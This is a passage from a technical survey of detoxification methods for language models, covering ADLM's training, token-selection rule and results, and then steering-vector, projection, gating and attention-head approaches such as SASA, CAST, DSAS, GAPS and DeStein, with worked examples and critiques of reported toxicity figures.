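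In ADLM, a developer has to train the projection block twice, first without the discriminator to obtain the old weights θ* and F, and then with all three losses. The penalty for changing the old weights therefore keeps the model close to one whose block has already learned to continue online comments, rather than to the original GPT-2, which has no such block.

ADLM also differs from the usual continual learning setting because the old training data remains available. EWC normally substitutes for data that the model no longer trains on, whereas L_LM keeps training ADLM on the same comments throughout. EWC still has a measurable effect. Removing it lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.12 to 0.08 but raised perplexity.

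Kwak and colleagues print L_EWC with a minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. Because training minimises the total loss, a minus sign would reward the block for moving as far as possible from θ*. But they report that raising λ makes the text more toxic and lowers its perplexity, as a penalty with a plus sign would.

Their value for λ, 0.1, is hard to reuse because they don't describe how they computed the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several ways of doing this on image classification. The exact method averages over every possible label. The common method that needs the least compute squares the summed gradient of a whole batch instead of squaring each example's gradient, and on one test its best λ was orders of magnitude larger than the exact method's. On a harder test, the exact method reached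 84.9% accuracy, compared with 83.3% to 83.8% for the approximations that avoid averaging over every label and 69.5% without EWC.

For a language model, the exact method would need a separate gradient for each of about 50,000 tokens at every position, so it has to be approximated. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) uses only the gradient for the correct answer, and computes it on MMLU questions to protect the model's knowledge of academic subjects. Computing F on other kinds of text could similarly help ADLM preserve more than comment-writing.

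### Data and settings

ADLM trains on the same Jigsaw comments as DExperts, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. This selection excludes comments that only a minority of annotators marked as toxic, so the block is not trained on borderline cases.

There are nine times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones, so without a correction the block would learn mostly from the non-toxic comments. Kwak and colleagues write in the main text that they weight the language-modelling and discriminator losses by class, and in the appendix that they duplicate the toxic comments until both classes are the same size. Either method would balance the training. With duplication, each toxic comment appears about nine times per pass through the data, or 26 times over the three passes of training.

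Training runs on a single graphics card, using 128-token sequences in batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

### Choosing a token from two runs

At generation time, GPT-2 processes the text as usual and the discriminator plays no part. The projection block runs once with the non-toxic vector and once with the toxic vector, which gives two logits for every token, o⁺ and o⁻. If the toxic run gives a token the higher logit, the program lowers that token's non-toxic logit by α times the gap. Otherwise it leaves the non-toxic logit unchanged:

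o_new = o⁺ + α × min(0, o⁺ − o⁻)

Kwak and colleagues set α to 4 for detoxification. The table applies the rule to invented logits for "My neighbour is a complete", the prompt from the DExperts example.

| Token | Non-toxic logit | Toxic logit | New logit | Probability in the non-toxic run | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 3.0 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 39% | 0.02% |
| stranger | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 47% | 83% |
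| mystery | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 14% | 17% |

Sampling from the non-toxic run alone would still produce "idiot" 39% of the time. Contrasting it with the toxic run reduces that probability to almost zero. The logit of "mystery" falls slightly, but its probability rises because "idiot" loses so much.

The two runs act as an expert and an anti-expert inside one block. For a token the toxic run favours, the rule equals (1 + α)o⁺ − αo⁻. Liu and colleagues used this formula, with the logits of unmodified GPT-2 in place of o⁺, for the version of DExperts that has no separate expert.

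The full DExperts also raises the logits of tokens that are more likely under its expert model, while ADLM only lowers logits. If ADLM applied the gap in both directions, the logit of "stranger" would rise to 4.4 and the word would have 94% of the probability, leaving 6% for "mystery". Lowering logits only keeps more variety among harmless words.

DExperts also starts from the logits of the unmodified base model, so any style that its two experts share cancels out. ADLM starts from the non-toxic run of a block trained on comments, so o⁺ contains any commenting style the block has learned, and the contrast with the toxic run doesn't remove it.

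The one-sided rule also has a technical weakness because it compares raw logits from the two runs. Adding the same number to every logit in a run leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the language-modelling loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. If every toxic logit in the table were higher by 1, the toxic run would assign the same probabilities, but the program would now penalise all three tokens, and "stranger" would end up at 94%. Comparing log probabilities instead would avoid this.

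### Toxicity results

Kwak and colleagues ran the standard test, scored by Perspective, on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
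| Attribute conditioning | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| DAPT | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GeDi | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| DExperts | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| ADLM | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

ADLM has the lowest toxicity in every column. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt ends with the claim that headlines were designed to make a man named Robertson "look like". GPT-2 completed it with an obscene insult, and ADLM with "an activist, rather than an actual researcher".

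The comparison with DExperts and GeDi is more reliable than the one with unmodified GPT-2, whose scores probably come from an older version of Perspective. Kwak and colleagues generated the DExperts and GeDi texts themselves and presumably scored them at about the same time as ADLM's. In that comparison, ADLM lowers expected maximum toxicity from 0.28 to 0.22 on non-toxic prompts, and from 0.31 to 0.28 on toxic prompts, where GeDi was the strongest competitor.

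These gains are moderate and were measured at one strength setting per method. Raising α lowers toxicity in both ADLM and DExperts but makes the text less fluent. ADLM's text had a higher perplexity than DExperts' text, so some of ADLM's lead may come from stronger steering.

GeDi's scores are odd because it appears less toxic on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones. *PG-CE* (2025), which ran the same baselines on GPT-2 Large, found the usual order, with GeDi's expected maximum toxicity at 0.39 on non-toxic prompts and 0.43 on toxic ones. But its results support the table's broader pattern, in which DExperts does better than GeDi on non-toxic prompts and worse on toxic ones.

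Mixing old and new toxicity scores can be misleading. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 for unmodified GPT-2 Large alongside a DAPT score of 0.428 that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, when the unmodified model scored 0.527. This makes training on clean text appear to increase toxicity. *Goodtriever* (2023) avoided the problem by rescoring the older methods' published texts with one version of Perspective.

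Kwak and colleagues also broke the results down by type of toxicity. ADLM reduced every type that Perspective measures, including threats, on which DExperts did badly. They attribute DExperts' poor result to its reliance on GPT-2's original latent space, which they think limits how far it can change the model's behaviour. That explanation is doubtful, since DExperts can change any logit by any amount if its two experts' logits differ enough. ADLM's larger α might explain the difference just as well.

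Neither ADLM nor the other methods did well on flirtation, but this seems to be partly a problem with the scorer, Perspective. Kwak and colleagues found that it gave high flirtation scores to ordinary sentences containing words such as "she", "her" and "women".

### Which parts of ADLM matter

Kwak and colleagues ran an ablation on non-toxic prompts, removing or changing one part of the method at a time to see how much each contributed.

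| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| ADLM without balancing | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| ADLM with all weights trained | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ADLM without the discriminator | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Full ADLM | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Balancing the classes matters most. Without it, expected maximum toxicity drops by only 0.08, compared with 0.29 for the full method. Even the 0.08 may be an artefact of scoring GPT-2 with an older version of Perspective. If a newer version rated the smallest GPT-2 about as low as GPT-2 Large (0.385), the unbalanced block would be no better than no block.

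In ADLM, one set of weights serves both modes, and the non-toxic comments contribute nine times as much to the loss, so the toxic run probably ends up too similar to the non-toxic run. That leaves only small gaps for α to multiply. A shortage of toxic text can't explain this result, since DExperts worked well with only about 650 comments. DExperts trains its expert and anti-expert separately, so the size of one dataset doesn't affect the other model.

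Without the discriminator, ADLM still achieves about two thirds of its reduction in expected maximum toxicity and comes close to DExperts' 0.28. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training one block in two modes and contrasting them. The discriminator seems to matter more for toxicity probability, which it lowers from 0.12 to 0.04, but that metric's 0.5 threshold can exaggerate a moderate shift.

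Kwak and colleagues take the result as support for their hypothesis that a well-separated latent space is the key to detoxification. A simpler explanation is that the discriminator may just have the same effect as a larger α. It pushes the two modes apart, which widens the gaps between their logits, and α multiplies those same gaps. If the discriminator made every gap one and a half times as large, raising α from 4 to 6 without the discriminator would lower the penalised logits just as much. The published ablation doesn't compare versions with and without the discriminator at the same perplexity, adjusting α for each, which would be needed to show that it does something more.

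The version without the discriminator is also close to the block used as θ* in elastic weight consolidation. The penalty therefore pulls the full model towards a block with an expected maximum toxicity of about 0.31, which explains why a larger λ makes the output more toxic.

Training all of GPT-2's weights gave worse results than freezing them, although it allows more of the model to adapt. Fine-tuning on so many repeated comments may have disturbed the hidden states that the new block relies on. The larger model may also have needed a different learning rate or α. The frozen version produces less toxic text and takes less compute to train, so there is little reason to prefer full fine-tuning here.

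### How the paper defines toxicity probability

The appendix of the ADLM paper describes toxicity probability as the fraction of a prompt's continuations that are toxic. If five of 25 continuations score above 0.5, for example, it gives the probability as 0.2. Under the standard definition, which Gehman and colleagues introduced, such a prompt counts fully because at least one continuation is toxic.

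The difference would matter a lot if the table mixed the two measures, because the toxic fraction is never higher than the standard figure and is usually far lower. The scores for GPT-2 and PPLM match those of Gehman and colleagues, so they follow the standard definition. Kwak and colleagues calculated the DExperts score themselves, and it seems to follow the standard definition too. They report 0.08, while Liu and colleagues found 0.118 under that definition with experts of the same size. If a similar share of prompts produced any toxic continuations here, a toxic fraction of 0.08 would mean that about two thirds of those prompts' continuations were toxic, which is implausible for non-toxic prompts. Kwak and colleagues therefore probably used the standard definition but described it incorrectly in the appendix.

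Expected maximum toxicity is a check that doesn't depend on the wording. On non-toxic prompts, ADLM's highest score per prompt has a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.12. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, at most about 17% of these prompts could have led to a continuation scoring 0.5 or more. This limit is much higher than the reported 4% but still well below GPT-2's 48%.

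### Steering sentiment with the same method

Kwak and colleagues also trained ADLM on positive and negative film reviews to see whether it could control attributes other than toxicity. They used prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continues in one tone and tried to steer the continuations towards the opposite. A sentiment classifier measured the share of positive continuations. The table adds a second DExperts result from Liu and colleagues, who are the source of all the figures except ADLM's.

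| Method | Positive continuations of negative prompts (higher is better) | Positive continuations of positive prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 0% | 99% |
| GeDi | 27% | 40% |
| DExperts, medium experts | 33% | 40% |
| DExperts, large experts | 36% | 36% |
| ADLM | 50% | 55% |

ADLM was the best method at making negative prompts positive but clearly worse than GeDi and DExperts at the reverse. It shifted the output by 50 percentage points toward positive and 44 toward negative, while the other two were much better at making text negative than positive. The average shift across both directions was 47 points for ADLM and 46 or 50 for DExperts, depending on the size of its experts.

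The paper's table makes it hard to compare ADLM with the baselines. For DExperts, it includes only results for the medium experts, although the large ones did better in both directions. It also lists DAPT's scores as 44% and 62%, but in the original table those scores belong to the positive and negative experts used alone, and DAPT scored 14% and 87%. The baselines steered GPT-2 Large, while ADLM probably used the smallest GPT-2. Kwak and colleagues also report no perplexity for this test.

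They conclude that ADLM can be applied to any attribute. It transfers to sentiment about as well as DExperts on average, which is encouraging for a method with a single extra block. But the results don't show that it would work for attributes that depend less on individual word choice, such as sarcasm or accuracy.

### The lack of an independent rerun

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of ADLM, so the evidence for its toxicity scores comes from its developers. The closest work is the replication of DExperts by Surana and colleagues, which reused the original experts and so didn't test their training.

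Kwak and colleagues have released their code, and training needs only one graphics card, so a rerun would take fairly little work and compute. The most informative rerun would generate new text from GPT-2, DExperts and ADLM at several strengths and score all of it with one fixed classifier. Including ADLM without the discriminator would show whether the discriminator achieves anything that a larger α can't.

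## Steering with fixed directions, subspaces and gates

ADLM trains about 7 million new weights and runs its projection block twice for every token. Several other methods change hidden states more simply, by adding a vector, removing a component or multiplying by a matrix. The newest do so only when the text seems to be turning toxic.

### Adding a steering vector

To make a steering vector, a developer runs the model on toxic and non-toxic texts, records the hidden states at one layer and subtracts one average from the other:

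v = μ_non-toxic − μ_toxic

During generation, the program adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h of each new token:

h ← h + αv

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 2) for toxic text and (0.8, 0.4) for non-toxic text. Then v is (−1.2, −1.6), and steering with α = 1 changes the state (3, 1) to (1.8, −0.6).

The effect of v depends on the layer where it is added. Adding v just before the output layer changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the text. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, call these fixed changes a soft blacklist. A vector added in a middle layer passes through the remaining blocks, so its effect on the next token can vary with the context.

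*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of steering vector on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Steering with the plain difference of averages lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 1.2% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.8% in Llama 3 8B. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.4 and 1.0 percentage points respectively. Activation Addition, an older variant that originally took its vector from a single pair of prompts, barely reduced toxicity in either model.

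When a model is steered at several layers, a change at one layer alters the states that reach the next. A developer can account for this by computing the vectors in order, with the earlier changes already applied. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, this lowered Gemma's share of toxic outputs from 1.12% to 0.68%. Their method also adds the differences left over from earlier layers, and reached 0.51%. Its advantage over the simpler sequential version is uncertain, since results varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs.

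### Removing a direction

Subspace projection removes the part of a hidden state that points in a toxic direction. For a direction r of length 1, the formula is

h ← h − (r · h) r

If r = (0.6, 0.8) and the state is (3, 1), their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the state's component along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting this component from the state leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to r.

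The table compares this with the steering vector from the earlier example, which points in exactly the opposite direction to r.

| Original state | After adding (−1.2, −1.6) | After removing direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1.8, −0.6) | (1.44, −1.08) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The second state has no component along r, so projection doesn't change it, while the steering vector moves it as far as it moves the first. But projection also removes negative components, so it moves a state that already points away from toxicity back to zero along r.

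*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, from February 2026, applies projection to the last hidden state before the output layer, using several directions at once. To find them, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts. They then deleted one token at a time from each continuation and labelled a token toxic if its removal lowered a classifier's score enough. For every toxic token, they computed the gradient of its log probability with respect to the hidden state. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, reduced these gradients to a few directions. If the columns of V are these directions, the program applies

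h ← h − βPh, where P = VVᵀ

A β of 1 would remove the whole toxic component. The researchers used 0.5 for Mistral 7B because perplexity rose sharply from about 0.7.

| Model | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4% → 31.4% | 7.7 → 9.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 39.3% → 25.9% | 9.0 → 12.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9% → 36.2% | 13.4 → 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3% → 53.9% | 30.0 → 30.2 |

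Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tests hardly changed in any of the models. Perplexity rose by 19% in Mistral 7B and by 36% in its instruction-tuned version, although the paper concludes that the method reduces toxicity without increasing perplexity.

The failure on GPT-2 Medium may have occurred because the last hidden state is the wrong place to intervene in that model. The researchers attribute it to the limited capacity of small models, which seems unlikely because DETOX, an older method that projects toxic directions out of a model's weights, cut the same model's toxicity to 24.5% in their own comparison.

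The directions may also capture little context. With a linear output layer, the gradient for a toxic token is that token's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output vectors. The method therefore mostly finds the directions of individual abusive words. Its sample outputs fit this interpretation. For example, where Mistral completed "full of" with an obscenity, the altered model wrote "full of it".

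### LM-Steer's matrix

Han and colleagues developed LM-Steer, which changes the output layer's vector for each token instead of the hidden state. If e is a token's output vector, LM-Steer replaces it with

e′ = (I + εW)e

Here I is the identity matrix, W is a learned square matrix and ε is the strength. The token's new logit is h · e + ε(h · We), so the adjustment depends on both the hidden state and the token. Multiplying h by I + εWᵀ and leaving the output vectors unchanged gives the same logits. Projection at the last layer is a special case in which εW equals −βP.

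Han and colleagues froze the base model and trained W on the Jigsaw comments to make non-toxic comments more probable when ε is positive and toxic comments more probable when ε is negative. For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, about 0.2% of the number of weights in the model.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, LM-Steer with GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.249 and a toxicity probability of 0.089. The paper compares these with 0.314 and 0.128 for DExperts, but Liu and colleagues published those figures in 2021, so some of the difference may come from changes in Perspective.

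The soft blacklist is a more useful comparison because Han and colleagues trained it themselves. It learns one fixed change per token, regardless of context, yet its expected maximum toxicity was 0.270, close to LM-Steer's. Its toxicity probability of 0.154 was higher than LM-Steer's, but its text had a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 28.3 for LM-Steer. Much of the measured toxicity evidently comes from words that a method can suppress without considering the context. LM-Steer's advantage on toxicity probability might shrink if the two methods were compared at the same perplexity.

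Four students also compared LM-Steer's text with GPT-2's on 50 generations. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and GPT-2's in 19%, with ties in the rest. If every student judged all 50, the count was 49 to 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### SASA's classifier in the latent space

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA), the most similar to ADLM among these methods. Both separate toxic from non-toxic text in the model's final hidden states. But ADLM uses its discriminator only to train a new block, while SASA leaves the hidden states unchanged and uses its classifier to choose tokens during generation.

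The classifier needs no gradient training. Ko and colleagues ran the base model on 2 million Jigsaw comments and recorded the hidden state g of each comment's last token. They assumed that the toxic and non-toxic states form two bell-shaped clouds with different centres but the same shape. Under that assumption, the best boundary between them is flat, and a formula gives it directly:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

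μ₁ and μ₂ are the average non-toxic and toxic states, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the shape of the clouds. The difference μ₁ − μ₂ is an ordinary steering vector. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

The margin is the distance of a state from the boundary:

m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

It is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. At each step, SASA computes the margin of the text with each likely candidate token added. It then applies a softmax to the margins, which gives every candidate a value π, and samples from

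softmax(z + βπ)

where z holds the base model's logits. Suppose there are only two candidates, with margins of 0.6 and −0.4. Their values of π are 0.73 and 0.27, so a β of 10 multiplies the odds of the safer token by about 100. With 100 candidates, the average π is only 0.01, which explains why the experiments used values of β up to 500.

RAD uses almost the same sampling rule but replaces π with a reward from a separate model. Ko and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best trade-off between a high expected π and a small change to the model's probabilities. The proof covers one token at a time and takes the classifier's margins as given, so it doesn't guarantee the least toxic text.

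The labels may cause some errors. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly 0, so their toxic class of nearly 600,000 comments includes many that most annotators considered harmless. ADLM's training data excludes such comments.

The main test used Llama 2 7B and the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
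|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 2 7B | 0.870 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.624 | 0.686 | 6.75 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.550 | 0.580 | 6.86 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 7.20 |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 7.33 |

At the highest steering strength, SASA produced less toxic and slightly more fluent text than RAD, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.426 against 0.481. But RAD was less toxic at a perplexity of about 6.8. RAD was also less toxic with GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.114 against SASA's 0.191 at a perplexity of about 10. In these tests, then, SASA had an advantage only under strong steering.

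RAD can also do better on Llama 2 than it did in Ko and colleagues' test. On non-toxic prompts with β at 50, they measured a toxicity probability of 0.086 for RAD, while Troshin and colleagues measured 0.01 using a reward model that shared Llama 2's vocabulary, though the two tests differed in other ways. SASA's lowest figure on non-toxic prompts was 0.021. SASA's main benefit is that it comes fairly close to RAD without needing a second language model.

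Adding a ban on 403 words cut SASA's expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.426 to 0.178, so explicit words accounted for much of the toxicity that SASA had left. The ban also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. SASA also reduced expected maximum toxicity on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.727 to 0.234, but in this test the model continued sentences rather than holding a conversation.

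### Why constant steering is wasteful

A plain steering vector changes every token, whether or not the text is toxic. If 6% of continuations are toxic, the vector also alters the other 94%, where it has no toxicity to remove and may make the text worse.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the damage using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. The researchers built a steering vector from 32 sentences about bananas and 32 refusals. When the vector was always on, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a remark about creating an instance of a "User" class. When a gate weakened the vector on unrelated text, the model wrote about an old man with many children, even at twice the overall strength.

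A gate multiplies the steering vector by a number g(h) between 0 and 1 that depends on the hidden state:

h ← h + α g(h) v

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* tested a similar idea with projection on Mistral 7B. When a classifier turned on projection only for text it predicted to be toxic, average toxicity fell to 28.6% and perplexity was 8.6. Both were lower than with constant projection at the last layer, which gave 31.4% toxicity and a perplexity of 9.2.

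### CAST and DSAS control when to steer

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, whose gate is either fully open or closed. CAST computes the cosine similarity between a hidden state and a separate condition vector, which represents the kind of content that calls for steering. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, the gate opens and CAST adds the steering vector.

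CAST is designed to make a model refuse certain requests, and its developers warn that it is highly sensitive to its settings. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, describes a grid search for choosing these settings. The search tries different layers in the first part of the model, thresholds and directions of comparison, and keeps the combination that best separates harmful from harmless prompts.

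In that implementation, CAST checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. This makes sense for refusals, because a harmful request is usually recognisable from the prompt. But it can miss toxic output, since a harmless prompt can lead to an insult and the gate would stay closed throughout the response.

DSAS, the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, recalculates the gate for every token and at every steered layer. Each gate is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that returns a probability:

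g(h) = ρ(θ · h + b)

The function ρ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and θ and b are learned. A token to which the classifier assigns a 10% probability of being toxic receives 10% of the full change.

Training uses 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral control sentences, plus 32 non-toxic sentences for the steering vector. Nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the classifier learns from the average hidden state of each sentence and then scores individual tokens. With so few examples and hidden states of more than a thousand dimensions, a classifier could separate the two groups using features that differ only by chance. To prevent this, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first reduce the states to the five directions in which they vary most.

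Researchers tested DSAS on prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, a dataset designed to provoke abuse. For each method, they chose the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

| Toxicity score | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
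| Constant steering vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Steering vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

DSAS improved on the constant vector in all three models. CAST did much worse than the constant vector in Gemma, so a badly fitting gate can be worse than using no gate.

The limits on perplexity and MMLU favour gated methods because both tests use clean text, on which a good gate stays nearly closed. A developer can therefore raise the steering strength a lot before either figure changes. Neither test measures how the model writes when the gate is open. In the banana experiment, for example, the gated vector turned a prompt about a monkey eating bananas into nonsense about a text file.

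### GAPS also selects dimensions

CAST and DSAS apply the whole vector once the gate opens. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two gates that select individual entries of the hidden state, called neurons in the paper.

GAPS fixes the separability gate before generation. For each neuron, the gate uses the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example produces a higher value in that neuron than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A probability of 0.5 means the neuron carries no information about toxicity. GAPS steers a neuron only if its probability differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, this keeps neurons with probabilities below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

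The posterior gate changes with every token. GAPS fits one bell curve to a neuron's values on toxic examples and another to its values on non-toxic ones. It steers the neuron only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, suppose the curves have the same width, with a toxic mean of 2 and a non-toxic mean of 0. GAPS would shift a value of 1.5, which is closer to the toxic mean, but leave a value of 0.3 unchanged.

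If m_sep and m_post are lists of zeros and ones from the two gates, the full update is

h ← h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post) ⊙ v

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, under the same kind of limits as in the DSAS test. The toxic rate is the share of all continuations that a classifier labelled toxic, with 10 continuations per prompt from RealToxicityPrompts.

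| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Probability of correct MMLU answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 15.88 | 0.570 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 15.70 | 0.569 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| DSAS with the separability gate | 2.06% | 16.34 | 0.571 |
| DSAS with the posterior gate | 1.26% | 15.29 | 0.572 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

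DSAS alone lowered the toxic rate from 6.52% to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS lowered it to 0.48%. The last column gives the average probability that the model assigned to the correct option, which reacts to smaller changes than accuracy does.

The difference between 3.52% and 0.48% probably exaggerates the benefit of GAPS. GAPS had higher perplexity than DSAS alone, and its MMLU figure was almost at the permitted minimum of 0.568. Fereidouni and colleagues tried a limited set of strengths, so a slightly stronger DSAS setting that they didn't test may also have been acceptable. In the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, the improvement was more modest, from 4.06% to 2.32%, and the posterior gate alone did better, at 1.86%. The posterior gate was the more useful of the two in most of their tests.

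### Steering attention heads

Another way to limit the change is to steer attention heads, the parallel computations inside each attention stage. Each head produces its own short vector, so a developer can compute a separate steering vector for each one.

In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) do this for every head in the model. They had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt and selected the 500 that Perspective scored as most toxic. GPT-4 then rewrote each one politely, keeping its meaning. They discarded pairs in which one text was much more probable than the other and computed the vectors from only 20 pairs. The two texts in a pair share a subject, so most of the difference between them should come from toxicity.

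DeStein also adjusts the strength for each head:

h ← h + α_probe α z

Here h is the head's output, z is its steering vector and α is the overall strength. α_probe is the accuracy of a small classifier at recognising toxic text from that head alone.

On an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts, DeStein lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and its toxicity probability from 0.567 to 0.061. Perplexity rose from 27.3 to 37.8. Larger models improved less. In Llama 2 13B, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.543 to 0.353, and MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.0%.

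Removing the accuracy weights barely changed expected maximum toxicity, which went from 0.203 to 0.207 in a test on 100 prompts. This is probably because guessing already gives an accuracy of about 0.5, so a useless head still gets about half the weight of a perfect one. The source of the pairs mattered much more. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's own toxic texts with pairs from ParaDetox, a public dataset of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, expected maximum toxicity rose to 0.327.

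*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers only 5 to 36 attention heads in its main tests. An older method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), chooses the heads from which a classifier can best recognise the unwanted property. Wang and colleagues argue that a head can contain this information without causing toxic output. They instead estimate the probability that a head's signal is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that toxicity would occur with the signal and not without it.

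Wang and colleagues estimate a lower limit from ordinary data, because nobody can observe the same text both with and without the signal. A neural network first summarises what all the heads have in common, such as the topic. A linear model then predicts toxicity from this summary and one head's output, and the head scores highly if its output contributes a lot to the prediction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate could select the wrong heads if the summary misses something important.

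CausalDetox had lower average toxicity than ITI for all four models on all three datasets. The largest advantage was 5.34 percentage points, for Qwen 7B on ParaDetox, where the average Detoxify score was 0.456 without steering, 0.435 with ITI and 0.381 with CausalDetox. For Llama 3 8B on prompts derived from ToxiGen, the scores were 0.250, 0.208 and 0.183, in the same order. Two people also rated 60 texts from Llama 3 without knowing which method produced them. They marked 24.0% of the unmodified model's texts as toxic, 20.3% of ITI's and 18.4% of CausalDetox's, so the two methods differed by about one text in a sample of 60.

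A second version of CausalDetox computes a new vector for each input from similar training examples, because insults and threats may need different corrections. It lowered Llama 3's score on the ToxiGen prompts only from 0.183 to 0.173 and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8.

### What each method needs

These methods differ mainly in the data they need and the choices they leave to the developer.

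| Method | Labelled examples | Where it acts | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Dozens of toxic and non-toxic texts | One or more chosen layers | Strength α |
| Projection in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* | 2,000 toxic prompts and a classifier | Last hidden state | Strength β, number of directions |
| LM-Steer | Jigsaw comments | Output vectors | Strength ε |
| SASA | 2 million Jigsaw comments | Token choice | Strength β |
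| CAST | Harmful and harmless prompts | Chosen layers | Strength, condition layer, threshold |
| DSAS | 32 control texts besides those for the vector | Attention outputs | Strength λ |
| GAPS | The same texts as the vector | One chosen layer | Strength α, separability threshold |
| DeStein | 20 to 40 pairs | All attention heads | Strength α |
| CausalDetox | Matched toxic and non-toxic pairs | Selected attention heads | Strength α, number of heads |

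Unlike DeStein, SASA can't work from a few dozen texts, because it has to invert the covariance matrix of the model's hidden states. In Llama 2 7B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 examples.

No single layer is generally best for steering, so a developer has to test several layers on each new model. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* found the largest effect at the last layer of Mistral, while the main GAPS experiments steered layer 15 and CAST searches for its condition in the first part of the model.

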